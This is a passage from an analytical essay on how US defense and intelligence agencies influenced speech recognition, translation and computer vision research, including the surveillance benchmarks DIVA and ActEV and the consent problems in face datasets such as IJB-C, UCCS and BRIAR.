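In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the man who led IBM's speech group, Liberman recalls that most American companies and universities either left speech research or worked on very limited problems, such as recognizing isolated words from a small vocabulary.

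IBM kept going. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, gives the company's surprising reason for starting in 1972: it was worried that computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and speech recognition promised to use up a lot of computing. His group treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a sound A, the machine looks for the words W that give the largest value of:

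P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say those words at all. Suppose a sound fits "at new moon on Friday" twice as well as "at noon on Friday", but people say the second phrase a hundred times as often. The product is then 50 times larger for the second phrase, so the machine writes that one.

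By 1984 IBM's speech recognition group had a system with a 5,000-word vocabulary that ran at close to the speed of speech, though users had to pause between words and train it on their voices. DARPA's first tests, in 1987, used only about 1,000 words, but in continuous speech. The measure of difficulty behind those tests, perplexity, also came from IBM. Perplexity is 2^H, where H is the average uncertainty about the next word in bits, so eight equally likely words give an H of 3 and a perplexity of 8. The 1987 tests had a perplexity of about 60.

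IBM is an imperfect comparison, because it had benefited from government research. It sent people to the meetings of ARPA's speech project in the 1970s, and it hired James and Janet Baker, who had built what Jelinek considered clearly the best of that project's systems. The Bakers' system used hidden Markov models. Leonard Baum and his colleagues had worked out much of the mathematics of these models in the 1960s at an Institute for Defense Analyses center that served the NSA, and James Baker had learned about it in a summer job at the institute. The NSA therefore has a good claim to some credit for the central method of speech recognition, but for employing mathematicians, not for setting a shared test or a numerical target.

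Other groups also continued work on speech recognition and translation despite the end of American government funding. Bell Laboratories resumed speech recognition after John Pierce left in 1971 and concentrated on small vocabularies for telephone services. Engineers at NEC in Japan developed ways of matching speech to stored templates despite differences in speaking speed. Canada was using a system to translate weather forecasts by 1977, and the European Commission and the Japanese government both paid for translation research.

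Most of that translation work relied on hand-written rules. The statistical approach came from IBM, which began applying its speech-recognition formula to translation in 1987, with French text in place of the sound and English in place of the spoken words. The system learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. A reviewer for a 1988 conference rejected the first results, writing, "The crude force of computers is not science." DARPA helped to pay for the work only from the early 1990s, so IBM started it without the agency's money.

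DARPA did more to spread the new methods than to invent them. IBM had been teaching courses on its approach since 1980, but many people were unconvinced. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure the approach "could not possibly be useful". About five years later, he began meeting Jelinek regularly at gatherings DARPA organized.

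The Linguistic Data Consortium has a similar history. The idea came at least partly from IBM, but it needed a public sponsor. By Jelinek's account, he went to DARPA in 1987 to ask for a large national collection of text, and Charles Wayne's superior assigned Wayne to organize it. IBM could not sensibly run the collection itself, because the owners of texts would have charged such a rich company too much. Jelinek thought only a university could run it.

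There is good evidence that DARPA rebuilt American academic research on speech. It plausibly also brought accurate speech recognition forward by several years, since universities adopted statistical methods soon after its tests began, but cheaper computers were also pushing universities toward those methods. The claim that DARPA's tests produced the statistical approach is weak, because IBM was already using it.

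### Face recognition and the company networks

The agencies have a reasonable claim to credit for progress in recognizing faces in posed photographs. Errors had fallen a long way by 2006, well before deep learning, and government agencies ran the main tests. But companies also had a commercial reason to improve their products, because governments were buying them for visas and passports. The tests plausibly accelerated progress, but nobody can compare these companies with a similar set that never took the tests.

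The agencies can claim much less credit for progress on everyday photographs. The largest jump came from Facebook and Google, which used neither pictures nor tests from the agencies. Janus began only in 2014, the year Facebook published DeepFace, so it can't have caused that success.

Accuracy on the Janus benchmark rose quickly, but Janus teams were using methods that were improving everywhere, so the trend can't be credited to the program alone. Some smaller gains are easier to trace to the program. For example, the Maryland team developed a better way to combine photographs with video, and it had a reason to work on this because Janus scored systems on whole collections of pictures.

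### Who paid for ImageNet

A university group led by Fei-Fei Li, first at Princeton and then at Stanford, built ImageNet, the image collection used in the contest that AlexNet won in 2012. The group took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning, and searched for matching pictures on sites such as Flickr. Hardt and Recht report that about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries then checked whether each picture matched its category. The yearly contest ran from 2010 to 2017 and used 1,000 of the categories.

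The 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet acknowledges university fellowships, a National Science Foundation grant, and research grants from companies including Google and Microsoft, but no intelligence agency. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, has said that all her federal grant applications for it failed. ImageNet took its list of nouns from WordNet, which the Office of Naval Research funded first and DARPA and ARDA funded later. This remote connection is a weak basis for crediting the agencies with ImageNet, since Li's group could have found a list of nouns elsewhere.

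AlexNet came from the University of Toronto, where Alex Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. His supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, had left the United States in 1987, partly because he did not want military funding. Bao, Lu and Li (2026) write in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* that most machine learning researchers did not see the change coming, and that funding agencies usually respond to a new approach more slowly than journals and conferences do. They attribute the agencies' slowness partly to review panels, which tend to mark down unfamiliar proposals. DARPA's managers do not need a panel's approval. The agency opened a program called Deep Learning in 2009, before AlexNet, but the decisive result came from the group in Canada.

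The agencies' influence on ImageNet is easier to see in the format of its contest, part of which probably came indirectly from agency-run tests. The organizers gave everyone the same training pictures, withheld the answers to the test and published a ranking. They modeled the contest on PASCAL VOC, a yearly object-recognition competition that European researchers had started in 2005 with European Union support. PASCAL VOC used a measure called average precision, which came from research on document search and had become routine through TREC.

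That format mattered because many researchers who had doubted neural networks could now see one beat every rival on the same pictures. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), the computer scientist Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that deep learning might have taken many more years to win acceptance without benchmarks like ImageNet. If he is right, the agencies may have influenced AI most through the ImageNet contest, which they did not run or fund.

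### Credit for the method

This suggests that the agencies' lasting contribution was the method of shared testing rather than any particular system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* takes this view, arguing that DARPA had the authority and money to make the method a norm, and that this norm encouraged the move from hand-written rules to machine learning.

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho argues that challenge problems had repeatedly brought weak systems to human-level performance on faces, fingerprints, voices and text before anyone was using deep learning. He thinks other methods might have done as well as neural networks with the same money and attention. The record on faces supports only part of this, because progress there also depended on having a better method. Older methods became very accurate on posed portraits, but a government system did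 badly on the varied pictures in the first Janus benchmark, and neural networks soon did much better.

There is also good evidence that shared data would have spread without DARPA. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began putting datasets online to compare his methods with a rival's. He thought it "ridiculous" that the field had no such service. Hardt and Recht partly credit his collection, the UCI Machine Learning Repository, with making separate training and test data standard in machine learning. By 1995 researchers were complaining that the repository encouraged dull papers reporting tiny improvements.

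However, Aha's collection had no referee and no hidden answers. Those were the more expensive parts of DARPA's method, and unpaid volunteers were less likely to provide them year after year. AI would have had benchmarks without DARPA, but there is good evidence that DARPA made refereed tests normal in speech and language research, and its example plausibly influenced the rest of machine learning.

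If the agencies deserve credit for the method, they also deserve some blame for its harms. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch's charge that pursuing higher scores through larger datasets has led to privacy and copyright violations, emotional harm to underpaid data workers, and heavy energy use. The agencies' share of the blame, like their share of the credit, is probably modest because companies and universities chose to scale up the method.

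### Industry becomes the main funder

The effect of public money depends on who else is willing to fund the research, and in speech and language this changed during the 2010s. In 2017 the annual Jelinek workshop on speech and language technology ran entirely on industry money for the first time. The government had funded research in the field almost continuously for three decades, but companies could now spend far more than a typical grant provided.

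Agencies and companies also wanted different things. Someone at a conference once asked a Microsoft researcher why he worked on translation out of English when much of the field was translating into it. He suggested that the government wanted to listen to the rest of the world, while Microsoft wanted to sell to it.

As the companies moved ahead, they kept much of their data to themselves. Hardt and Recht wrote in 2021 that speech recognition had no major open benchmark with enough data to train a system as good as the commercial ones. Researchers also came to depend on companies' models. Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7% of the papers in the main language-processing archive in 2021 cited BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One of their interviewees compared the largest models to the Large Hadron Collider, an instrument too expensive for most institutions to build.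 Gururaja and colleagues point out that, unlike most of these models, the collider is a public project.

A new government program to improve English dictation would now mostly pay for work that companies would do anyway. The agencies could still make a large difference in languages with few paying customers, so Babel's recordings of Igbo and Guarani are a better example of progress that wouldn't have happened without the agencies than most of the famous successes. That opportunity has shrunk, however, because in 2023 Meta released speech recognition models covering more than 1,100 languages.

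## Whether the choice of task turned research toward surveillance

Public money can change which problems researchers work on without changing how fast error rates fall overall. If an agency persuades ten laboratories to switch from X-rays to parking-lot video, image recognition as a whole may advance no faster, but software for watching parking lots will improve sooner and software for reading X-rays later. An agency could therefore have affected what people use the technology for even if it contributed little to the technical gains.

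Several recent studies argue that computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video, leans heavily toward surveillance, and link this to the field's military history. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as surveillance.

### Sorting the hard cases

Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, contrast a neutral definition of surveillance with a negative one. The neutral definition covers any attention to a person or to things associated with that person, which would include using a baby monitor. The negative definition, which they prefer, covers gathering information in ways that involve actual or potential harm, coercion or control. It is closer to what most people mean by the word but hard to apply to a research paper, because almost any method could be used to do harm.

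It is more useful to judge research by whether an organization would use the system to gather information about particular people or groups to watch them or act on them. By this standard, detecting pedestrians from a car is not surveillance, because the car only has to detect that somebody is in the road, not identify them, and it can discard the data a moment later. Using the same detector in a fixed camera that records everyone who enters a clinic would be surveillance.

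Tracking a person across cameras, which researchers call re-identification, is nearly always surveillance. The system may never identify the person by name, but its purpose is to record one individual's movements. Whether counting a crowd is surveillance depends on who is being counted and who is counting. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) point out in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* that shops use it to measure customer traffic and that governments can use it to monitor protests. Searching news video for floods is ordinary library work, but searching it for every appearance of one opposition politician is surveillance. It is a mild form because the footage is already public.

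The name of a task therefore often isn't enough to tell whether it turned research toward surveillance. The benchmark is better evidence, because whoever builds it has to decide where to put the cameras, what the system should look for and which mistakes matter.

### From the sponsor's need to the test

The choice of task can also shape research that doesn't involve cameras, such as translation. Kenneth Church thinks sponsors have considerable power to guide research through choices such as whether to translate into English, as the agencies wanted, or out of it, as Microsoft did. The basic statistics are the same in both directions, but a system that translates Arabic into English has to interpret Arabic word endings, while one that translates into Arabic has to produce them correctly. Years of tests in one direction produce data, scores and experienced researchers for that direction.

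In computer vision, the sponsor's needs shape research through the list of things a system must find. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) describes DARPA's 2010 call for Mind's Eye, a program to build a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles. The call's examples of actions to recognize included a vehicle approaching a checkpoint and a person leaving a building. The camera was also supposed to account for what it could not see. If someone carried an object into a building and came out without it, the camera should infer that the object was still inside.

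IARPA was even more explicit when planning DIVA (Deep Intermodal Video Analytics), a program on security video. In *Deep Intermodal Video Analytics*, a set of slides shown to possible bidders, program manager Adams (2016) compared the objects in two popular academic benchmarks with the ones intelligence agencies cared about. Of 200 ImageNet categories, he marked only three as of real interest: backpack, car and person. From COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, he kept person, car, truck, backpack and knife, and left out categories such as banana, teddy bear and giraffe. The agencies wanted weapons, license plates, uniforms, facial hair and blueprints, which the academic collections mostly lacked.

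These slides are good evidence that IARPA wanted to change the direction of research. They also suggest that the academic benchmarks had not reflected the agencies' priorities, since Adams would otherwise have had less reason to complain.

### VIRAT and Aladdin

DARPA's VIRAT program aimed to make surveillance video searchable by what people and vehicles were doing. Its most lasting product was a public dataset of scripted and spontaneous activity. *MEVA* (Corona, Osterdahl and colleagues, 2020) reports that the dataset has 29 hours of video, 23 types of activity and 17 non-overlapping camera views. Researchers were still using it years later. *TRECVID 2020* (2021), a report on NIST's yearly video-search tests, lists 18 activities for the 2019 test on VIRAT footage and 35 for the 2020 test.

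Adams told bidders that IARPA's Aladdin program had instead concentrated on YouTube-style videos, many of them instructional, in which people make their actions easy to see. IARPA describes the program as combining video, audio and search technology to find things in large video collections. The related NIST test, Multimedia Event Detection, ran from 2010 to 2017. According to NIST, systems had to process a collection before receiving a user's description of an event, and then find that event in the collection.

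Aladdin is the hardest of these programs to classify. An intelligence agency sponsored it, but a system that can find instructional videos is at least as useful to a video website or a home cook. Its choice of task probably pushed researchers toward video in general more than toward surveillance.

### DIVA and the ActEV tests

DIVA had a much narrower purpose. It aimed to detect activities in security camera video, both to alert guards as things happened and to help investigators after an attack. Adams's examples included abandoning a backpack, exchanging a suitcase, brandishing a weapon and rioting. The table shows his targets, which began from a very low level. Its first row gives the performance he quoted from NIST's earlier Surveillance Event Detection test.

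| Stage | Easier activities found | False alarms per hour | Harder activities found | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier NIST test | – | – | 8% | 100 |
| Phase 1 target | 50% | 10 | 15% | 40 |
| Phase 2 target | 67% | 2 | 30% | 8 |
| Phase 3 target | 80% | 0.5 | 75% | 4 |

Adams also set targets for speed and cost. At the end of the first phase, a system could take ten hours to process an hour of video on a $10,000 computer. By the end of the third, it had to keep up with live video on a $5,000 computer. These targets would matter to a guard waiting for an alert, but an academic group studying human movement would have had little reason to care about them.

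The research began in September 2017 with six teams. Purdue University (2020), whose researchers worked on IBM's team, reported that four teams reached the third phase. NIST created the ActEV (Activities in Extended Video) tests to support the program, according to its *Activities in Extended Videos Evaluation*.

VIRAT's footage was too limited for the later tests, so the contractor Kitware filmed about 100 actors for three weeks at a National Guard training center in Indiana. Corona and colleagues report that 38 ground cameras recorded more than 9,300 hours of video, and annotators labeled 144 of those hours. The researchers first gave each actor detailed instructions, but the actors concentrated so hard on being in the right place at the right time that they stopped behaving naturally. It worked better to direct small squads and let their members decide who would do what.

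The resulting dataset, MEVA, has labels for 37 activities. Corona and colleagues classify only two of them as threats: abandoning a package and stealing an object. The others include opening a door, hugging someone, reading a document, sending a text message and making a U-turn. Including ordinary actions is reasonable engineering, since complicated threats consist of them. But a system that learns these activities can describe the behavior of everybody on camera, nearly all of whom are doing nothing wrong.

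Adams told the trade publication Military Embedded Systems that the technology "does not track the identity of individuals". This is true if identity means a name, but following an unnamed person from camera to camera is still surveillance. His slides allowed face recognition only as a supporting technology and excluded tracking people across large camera networks. However, IARPA's *Deep Intermodal Video Analytics (DIVA)* listed re-identification and tracking across cameras with separate views among its research areas, and Kitware had the same actors appear on different cameras so that systems could learn to link their appearances.

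### How ActEV scored the systems

Activities have no fixed length and can overlap, which makes them harder to score than pairs of faces. In the 2018 test, NIST counted missed activities and false alarms per minute. From 2019 its main measure used the time that false alarms took up. For each activity, the two rates are:

Miss rate = activities missed / activities that occurred

Time-based false alarm rate = time falsely reported as the activity / time when the activity was not happening

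On the public leaderboard, a system got credit for an activity if it detected at least one second of it. A false alarm that lasted an hour would count once under the older measure but counts for the whole hour under the newer one. NIST calculated the rates for each activity and then averaged them.

According to IARPA's *Deep Intermodal Video Analytics*, the program's final goal was to detect 75% of activities while raising a false alarm only 2% of the time. For a rare activity on one camera, that is about 72 seconds of false alarms an hour. A guard monitoring 100 cameras for one such activity would, on average, have false alarms on two of them at any moment. With alerts for ten activities, the guard could have about 20 false alarms at once.

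IARPA says that DIVA's detectors found more than twice as many activities as a human control group. The control group consisted of crowdsourced workers rather than trained guards, and IARPA does not say how many false alarms the workers or the detectors raised. *From Leaderboard To Operations* (Ravichandran, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that when false alarms took up 2% of the time, the systems' miss rates were 10 to 20 percentage points higher at a site their developers had never seen than at the familiar one.

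Ravichandran and colleagues, who work at Kitware, also found that the tests had led to software that met the tests' requirements better than users' needs. Some code was written for exactly 37 activities. One prospective user recorded video at 60 frames a second instead of 30, and the detections were poor. Another wanted to detect a single activity but had no suitable counterexamples for training, because DIVA's teams had always used the other 36 activities for that purpose. A sponsor can therefore turn a research group toward surveillance without getting a surveillance system that is easy to use.

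### What vision papers and their patents are about

DIVA supported a handful of teams, so it can't show what happened to the whole field. The most ambitious attempt to find out is *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), a later version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It draws on more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

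Six researchers closely read a sample of 100 papers from 2010 onward and 100 patents that each cited one of the papers. For each document, they recorded the most personal kind of data its technology was meant to extract.

| What the technology extracts | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the human body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole human bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
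| Other personal information, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "objects" or "images" | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to the study's best-known figures: 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people.

Data about people is a much broader category than surveillance. A car's pedestrian detector and a police tracking system both belong in the second row. The third row includes a paper whose example is recognizing objects in a photograph of an office. Even without the third and fourth rows, 71% of papers and 65% of patents dealt with human bodies. But Kalluri and colleagues chose only papers that at least one patent had cited, so the figures describe research that somebody had found commercially interesting, not vision research in general.

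For the full collection, a patent counted as a surveillance patent if it contained any word on a list. Some of the words, such as "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", are good indicators, but the list also includes "hand", "office", "street", "purchase" and "recommend". A patent on factory robots would therefore seem to count if it used the phrase "on the other hand".

Kalluri and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes. They read ten randomly chosen patents for each word and dropped words that proved unreliable, including "store", which usually referred to computer memory. But ten patents per word is a small sample, and a single misleading word is enough to add a patent to the count.

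They report that the number of papers cited by surveillance patents grew more than fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In the 1990s, patents cited 664 papers, of which 50%, or about 330, were cited by at least one surveillance patent. In the 2010s, patents cited 2,327 papers, and the share was 79%, or about 1,840. If the share had stayed at 50%, the number would still have reached about 1,160, because patents were citing many more vision papers of every kind. Growth in the field therefore accounts for more than half of the increase. The rest comes from the rise in the share, which could indicate a change of direction.

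Kalluri and colleagues also compared the titles of papers, which doesn't depend on patents or their word list. Words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of the 1990s, and "semantic", "action" and "person" of the 2010s. This is probably their best evidence that the field turned toward people, though not necessarily toward surveillance.

### Why another study found 5.5%

Acharya and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked a narrower question and got a very different result. They used a language model to identify the tasks in about 260,000 English-language vision papers from 2015 to 2019. Only about 14,000 of them, or 5.5%, mentioned one of six surveillance tasks: face recognition, re-identification, action recognition, emotion recognition, crowd counting and detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system. The proportion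 was fairly stable over the five years.

Their figure is conservative because they left out general methods, vehicle tracking and papers that mentioned only "video surveillance". Adding such broad terms would still have kept it below 7%. However, when they grouped the 100 most common tasks of 2019, surveillance was the most common practical application. Most of the other tasks were general ones, such as detecting objects.

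The two results are compatible because most vision research is general, a small part of it names a surveillance task, and patents often apply the general part to people. In re-identification, for example, accuracy on a popular test with footage from six supermarket cameras rose to about 95% before leveling off. A leading 2019 paper suggested that general improvements in training neural networks had contributed more to this rise than methods designed for tracking people. In such cases, it is hard to tell whether research turned toward surveillance or only sped up, since faster progress across the field includes faster progress on surveillance.

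Kalluri and colleagues give a good reason not to count only the 5.5%. Researchers often call people "objects", so a paper on object detection may be about people without mentioning them. One paper in their sample never refers to humans in its text, but tiny labels in its first figure include "person" and "person sitting". Myra Cheng, who co-wrote the study, told 404 Media that this language makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences.

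### Sponsors and solicitations

Garcia and Katirai studied the field's sponsors instead of its research. They searched websites, news reports and six databases for military or surveillance work by the 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found such ties for 44% of the sponsors, with 136 (29%) tied to the military and another 70 (15%) to surveillance. About 30% of the sponsors with ties did not advertise them. The NSA had also been a sponsor.

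The 44% is a share of sponsors, not of their money or of the papers at the conferences. A large company counts as military if it has any documented military business, even if it sponsored the conference to recruit people for other work. Sponsoring the European conference cost €3,000 to €10,000 in 2004 and £5,000 to £17,500 in 2020, which is too little to redirect much research.

Garcia and Katirai reply that sponsorship also gives a company access to recruits and a place to show its products. One of their cases shows how a small sum can shape a task. In 2020 AnyVision, an Israeli surveillance company, labeled the images for a contest and offered €2,000 in prizes for face recognition that worked more equally across gender and skin color. The contest drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. Many participants presumably wanted to reduce discrimination, but a company that sells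 face recognition for monitoring people also benefits when the software makes fewer mistakes.

Widder and colleagues come closest to studying how government funding affects the direction of research. They collected 7,187 Defense Department documents inviting research proposals between 2007 and 2023 and read a selection closely. Calls for "basic research", which is supposed to have no specific application, often mentioned the battlefield. One call for research on laser sensing listed aiming artillery as a possible use. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" lets researchers avoid thinking about such uses.

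They call the relationship "mutual enlistment" because the researchers also influenced the department. The department's calls for research adopted fashionable methods soon after academics did. Officials revising a 2013 call for social science changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm. In 2017 and 2018, when deep learning already dominated computer vision, some calls complained of its "crippling fragility", and several prohibited deep learning. The department was so far behind the field that it is unlikely to have been steering all of it.

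### How much of this leads back to the agencies

None of these studies isolates intelligence funding. Kalluri and colleagues did not analyze who paid for the papers. Garcia and Katirai studied companies, and they acknowledge that their data show correlation, not causation. Widder and colleagues covered only the Defense Department, and they read calls for grant applications rather than the grants that followed. They describe their findings as indicative rather than as a survey.

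Patents are also weak evidence of use. Companies patent many things they never build, and lawyers have an incentive to list every possible application. Kalluri and colleagues answer that they relied on what researchers and inventors themselves wrote, so nobody can dismiss the uses as unforeseen. They also argue that the possibility of being watched makes people censor themselves, whether or not a company ever sells the system. They looked for designs that kept a person's data entirely under that person's control and found none among the 200 documents. These are strong answers to the claim that the research is neutral, but they don't help establish who turned it toward surveillance.

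Commercial demand would explain much of the pattern. Shops want to count customers, phone makers want phones to recognize their owners' faces, and advertisers want to know what people look at. Garcia and Katirai found few surveillance companies among the early sponsors and a rise from about 2014, when neural networks made face recognition much more accurate, which suggests that the companies came because the technology had started to work. But military sponsors already made up more than 78% of the small group that supported CVPR from 2009 to 2011, so military interest can't be explained in the same way.

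Where the research was done also makes it harder to argue that American agencies turned the field toward surveillance. The number of papers on re-identification roughly quadrupled between 2015 and 2019, the fastest growth of any large surveillance task in Acharya and colleagues' study. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 56% of those papers. IARPA is very unlikely to have paid for that work, though Chinese agencies and companies had their own reasons to want it.

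Garcia and Katirai are right that secrecy rules out the most direct evidence, since outsiders can rarely trace a paper to a finished military or police system. This justifies accepting indirect evidence, but not treating all of it as evidence about intelligence agencies. There is a strong case that the agencies influenced research on particular tasks, but a much weaker one that they turned computer vision as a whole toward surveillance. IARPA decided what DIVA's teams should detect, paid for the footage and dropped teams that fell behind. The ActEV benchmark also outlasted the program's main research phases, and *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023) includes another round of it.

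IARPA could test its own influence better than any outsider because it has the names of the groups that applied to DIVA, including those it turned down. If the funded groups moved toward security video and stayed there after 2021, while similar rejected groups went on to other subjects, the program probably changed the direction of their research. If the rejected groups made the same move, demand from elsewhere would be the better explanation.

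## Norms for collecting faces and reporting errors

Face recognition research needs photographs of many people, and its sponsors can require researchers to get their consent first. Sponsors can also make sure the public learns how often the resulting systems make mistakes, and about whom. American agencies did little to keep researchers asking for consent once the web made it easy to collect photographs without it, but they probably did more than anyone else to make the errors of companies' systems public.

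### Volunteers, government records and the web

Researchers have obtained faces from three main sources, which differ in what the people in the pictures agreed to.

| Source | Example | What the person agreed to | Who usually gets the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | FERET, 1993–1996 | Sitting for research photographs | Researchers who apply |
| Government records | Visa and arrest photographs in NIST's vendor tests | Applying for a visa, or nothing at all after an arrest | The testers |
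| The web | Labeled Faces in the Wild, 2007 | Usually nothing to do with research | Anyone who downloads the dataset |

Raji and Fried surveyed 133 face datasets made between 1976 and 2019, containing about 145 million pictures of 17.7 million people. To build the early ones, researchers had to hire photographers, find willing sitters and label every picture by hand. They often reported in their papers that the sitters had consented. The organizers of the first Face Recognition Vendor Test, in 2000, reported using unpaid volunteers who had been "briefed on the purpose of their participation".

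Such statements became less common once researchers turned to the web. The average dataset grew from about 11,000 pictures in 1996–2007 to 2.6 million after 2014, although a single collection of 50 million pictures accounts for about two-fifths of the later average. Nobody could have asked that many people for permission. Some researchers limited themselves to celebrities, or shared links instead of copies. Others were less careful, including one group that searched Google for words such as "baby" and "teenager" to add children to Labeled Faces in the Wild. Raji and Fried found that the makers of such collections rarely had even the parents' consent.

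Researchers turned to the web for faces mainly because it was convenient. Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets* describes how researchers used to pay people and obtain their signatures. Jonathon Phillips, who directed the FERET tests, says in the same article that the internet let researchers collect pictures far more efficiently, beginning with celebrities and sports stars. Anil Jain, who helped create the Janus benchmarks, told the National Institute of Justice that researchers could now "crawl the web and get millions of faces".

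If we count people instead of pictures, however, most of the faces in the survey came from governments. NIST's test data cover 14.4 million people, about four-fifths of the total. Visa applicants must submit a photograph and have no say in whether NIST later uses it to test software. The agencies led this practice, since only governments hold such records. But NIST does not share the photographs, whereas thousands of strangers can download a face from a web dataset.

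### The people in the Janus benchmarks

IARPA's Janus program needed pictures that nobody had posed for research, so its benchmarks used pictures from the web. NIST's guide to IJB-C, the last of the three main benchmarks, describes the subjects as "celebrities and Internet personalities" and the pictures as having Creative Commons licenses, which allow other people to copy a work without asking.

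Many of the people in the IJB-C benchmark were not celebrities in the usual sense. Adam Harvey, an artist who traces the origins of face datasets on his website Exposing.ai, found 5,757 of the benchmark's photographs on Flickr. He reports there that the list of names includes many activists, journalists and artists. A Financial Times investigation, reprinted as The Irish Times' *Who's using your face?*, found that an Al Jazeera journalist, three board members of the digital rights group EFF and at least three Middle Eastern political activists had been included without their knowledge.

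The benchmark's makers chose people with varied occupations because celebrities alone might not represent the world's population well. This was a reasonable way to try to make the test fairer, but it meant including people who had more to fear from being recognized than celebrities did.

A Creative Commons license covers copyright, which normally belongs to the photographer, so the person in the picture may never have consented. People who uploaded pictures of themselves did agree to let others copy the photos, but few can have expected an intelligence agency to use them to test face recognition. Appearing in a benchmark does not mean that an agency is looking for someone, however, because benchmarks are used to test software.

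### Photographs from an office window

In 2012 and 2013, Terrance Boult, a professor at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, photographed students and staff from an office window without telling them. *Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge* (Günther, Hu and colleagues, 2017) describes a camera 100 to 150 meters from a campus sidewalk that took one picture a second on 20 days. The dataset, UnConstrained College Students, identifies more than 1,700 people, but not by name.

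According to Harvey (2021), in *UnConstrained College Students Dataset*, the researchers timed the camera to run between classes, when the most people would walk past. The published files recorded when the camera took each picture. Anyone who knew a student's timetable could probably have used those times to help identify the student.

Harvey lists IARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the Special Operations Command among the sponsors, but they probably did not all fund the same work. KUNC's *Study On Colorado Springs Campus Took Secret Pictures To Enhance Facial Recognition* (2019) reports that the Navy funded Boult's research on recognizing faces at long range. Günther and colleagues acknowledge an IARPA contract, but its number dates from 2014, after the last photographs were taken, so IARPA probably funded the later labeling and the 2017 competition rather than the photography. Boult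 told Harvey that he had not given the data to any government agency when he collected them, and that no US agency appeared to have downloaded them for the competition.

Boult defended the project to KUNC, saying that people have no inherent right to privacy on a public sidewalk, that he had gathered no names without permission, and that he had waited five years before sharing the pictures. (Harvey dates their release to 2016, about three years after the last one was taken.) Boult also argued that if researchers don't improve face recognition, it will misidentify more people and violate their rights.

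The last argument is his best. Software tested only on posed portraits will make more mistakes on a street, and innocent people will suffer for them. People may also behave less naturally when they know about the camera. That justifies photographing them before telling them, but it doesn't justify leaving them uninformed for years. Boult got signed permission from some students to show their faces in illustrations, so asking afterwards was possible for at least some of them.

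The university withdrew the dataset in 2019, after Harvey's investigation, and it returned in 2024 for a new competition. In *Watchlist Challenge*, Kasım, Boult and colleagues (2024) answer the earlier criticism by saying that they removed the hidden timing information and that an ethics board had approved the original collection. According to the University of Zurich's *UCCS Watchlist Challenge*, entrants had to accept a license and show that a senior person in the field was involved to get the new version, which has more than 85,000 faces. These changes reduce the risk that somebody will identify a student, but they don't address the objection that nobody asked the students. Kasım and colleagues still present the subjects' unawareness as an advantage, because it resembles real surveillance.

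### BRIAR's volunteers

IARPA's BRIAR program, which worked on recognizing people from drones and at long range, went back to using volunteers. In January 2023 its researchers spent three weeks filming people at the College of DuPage, near Chicago. Rashid, in *National Lab Develops Face and Body Recognition Technology at COD*, reports that volunteers signed a consent form explaining the program's purpose. They walked around a field surrounded by cameras and drones, then through an indoor imitation of a city street, where they bought snacks with Monopoly money. They received $175 in gift cards for doing both parts, or $75 for the indoor part alone.

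*Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* (Jager, Cornett and colleagues, 2025) describes the other protections. Participants can withdraw at any time, and researchers need their further consent to publish pictures of them. Each person's data is labeled with a number instead of a name. An outside researcher who wants the data needs the government sponsor's approval, a signed agreement and a review by the ethics board. An ethics board also approved the Colorado photographs, so such approval does not by itself mean that the subjects agreed to take part.

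IARPA would have needed volunteers regardless of its views on consent, because the web had no suitable footage. Relying on volunteers affected who was in the data. Participation could take up to four hours. Cornett, Brogan and colleagues report in *Expanding Accurate Person Recognition to New Altitudes and Ranges* that the first collection, in eastern Tennessee, offered appointments only during business hours, at a site without public transportation, and that the volunteers were disproportionately white, female and over 50. The researchers improved the balance somewhat in the second collection by adding weekend appointments and moving to central Georgia. But Jager and colleagues report that volunteers in the third and fourth collections "overwhelmingly" described themselves as white.

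BRIAR asks permission from the people it records, but its systems also learn from images of people who were never asked. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), which describes Michigan State University's system, lists 3,194 people in the program's training data. The team also trained its face model on WebFace12M, a collection of about 12 million face images from the web.

### Whether the agencies led or followed

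The agencies followed others in using web photographs. University researchers released Labeled Faces in the Wild seven years before Janus began, and Facebook trained DeepFace on its own users' pictures. Klare and colleagues justified the first Janus benchmark partly by saying that systems had already reached the limit of what existing datasets could measure. The Janus benchmarks were also small by the standards of the time. IJB-C has about 21,000 still images, while Harvey's *MegaFace* describes a dataset built from 3.3 million photographs in 48,383 Flickr users' albums. Harvey's *Creative Commons Biometrics* (2022) shows that IBM and Google used Creative Commons images for their own face datasets.

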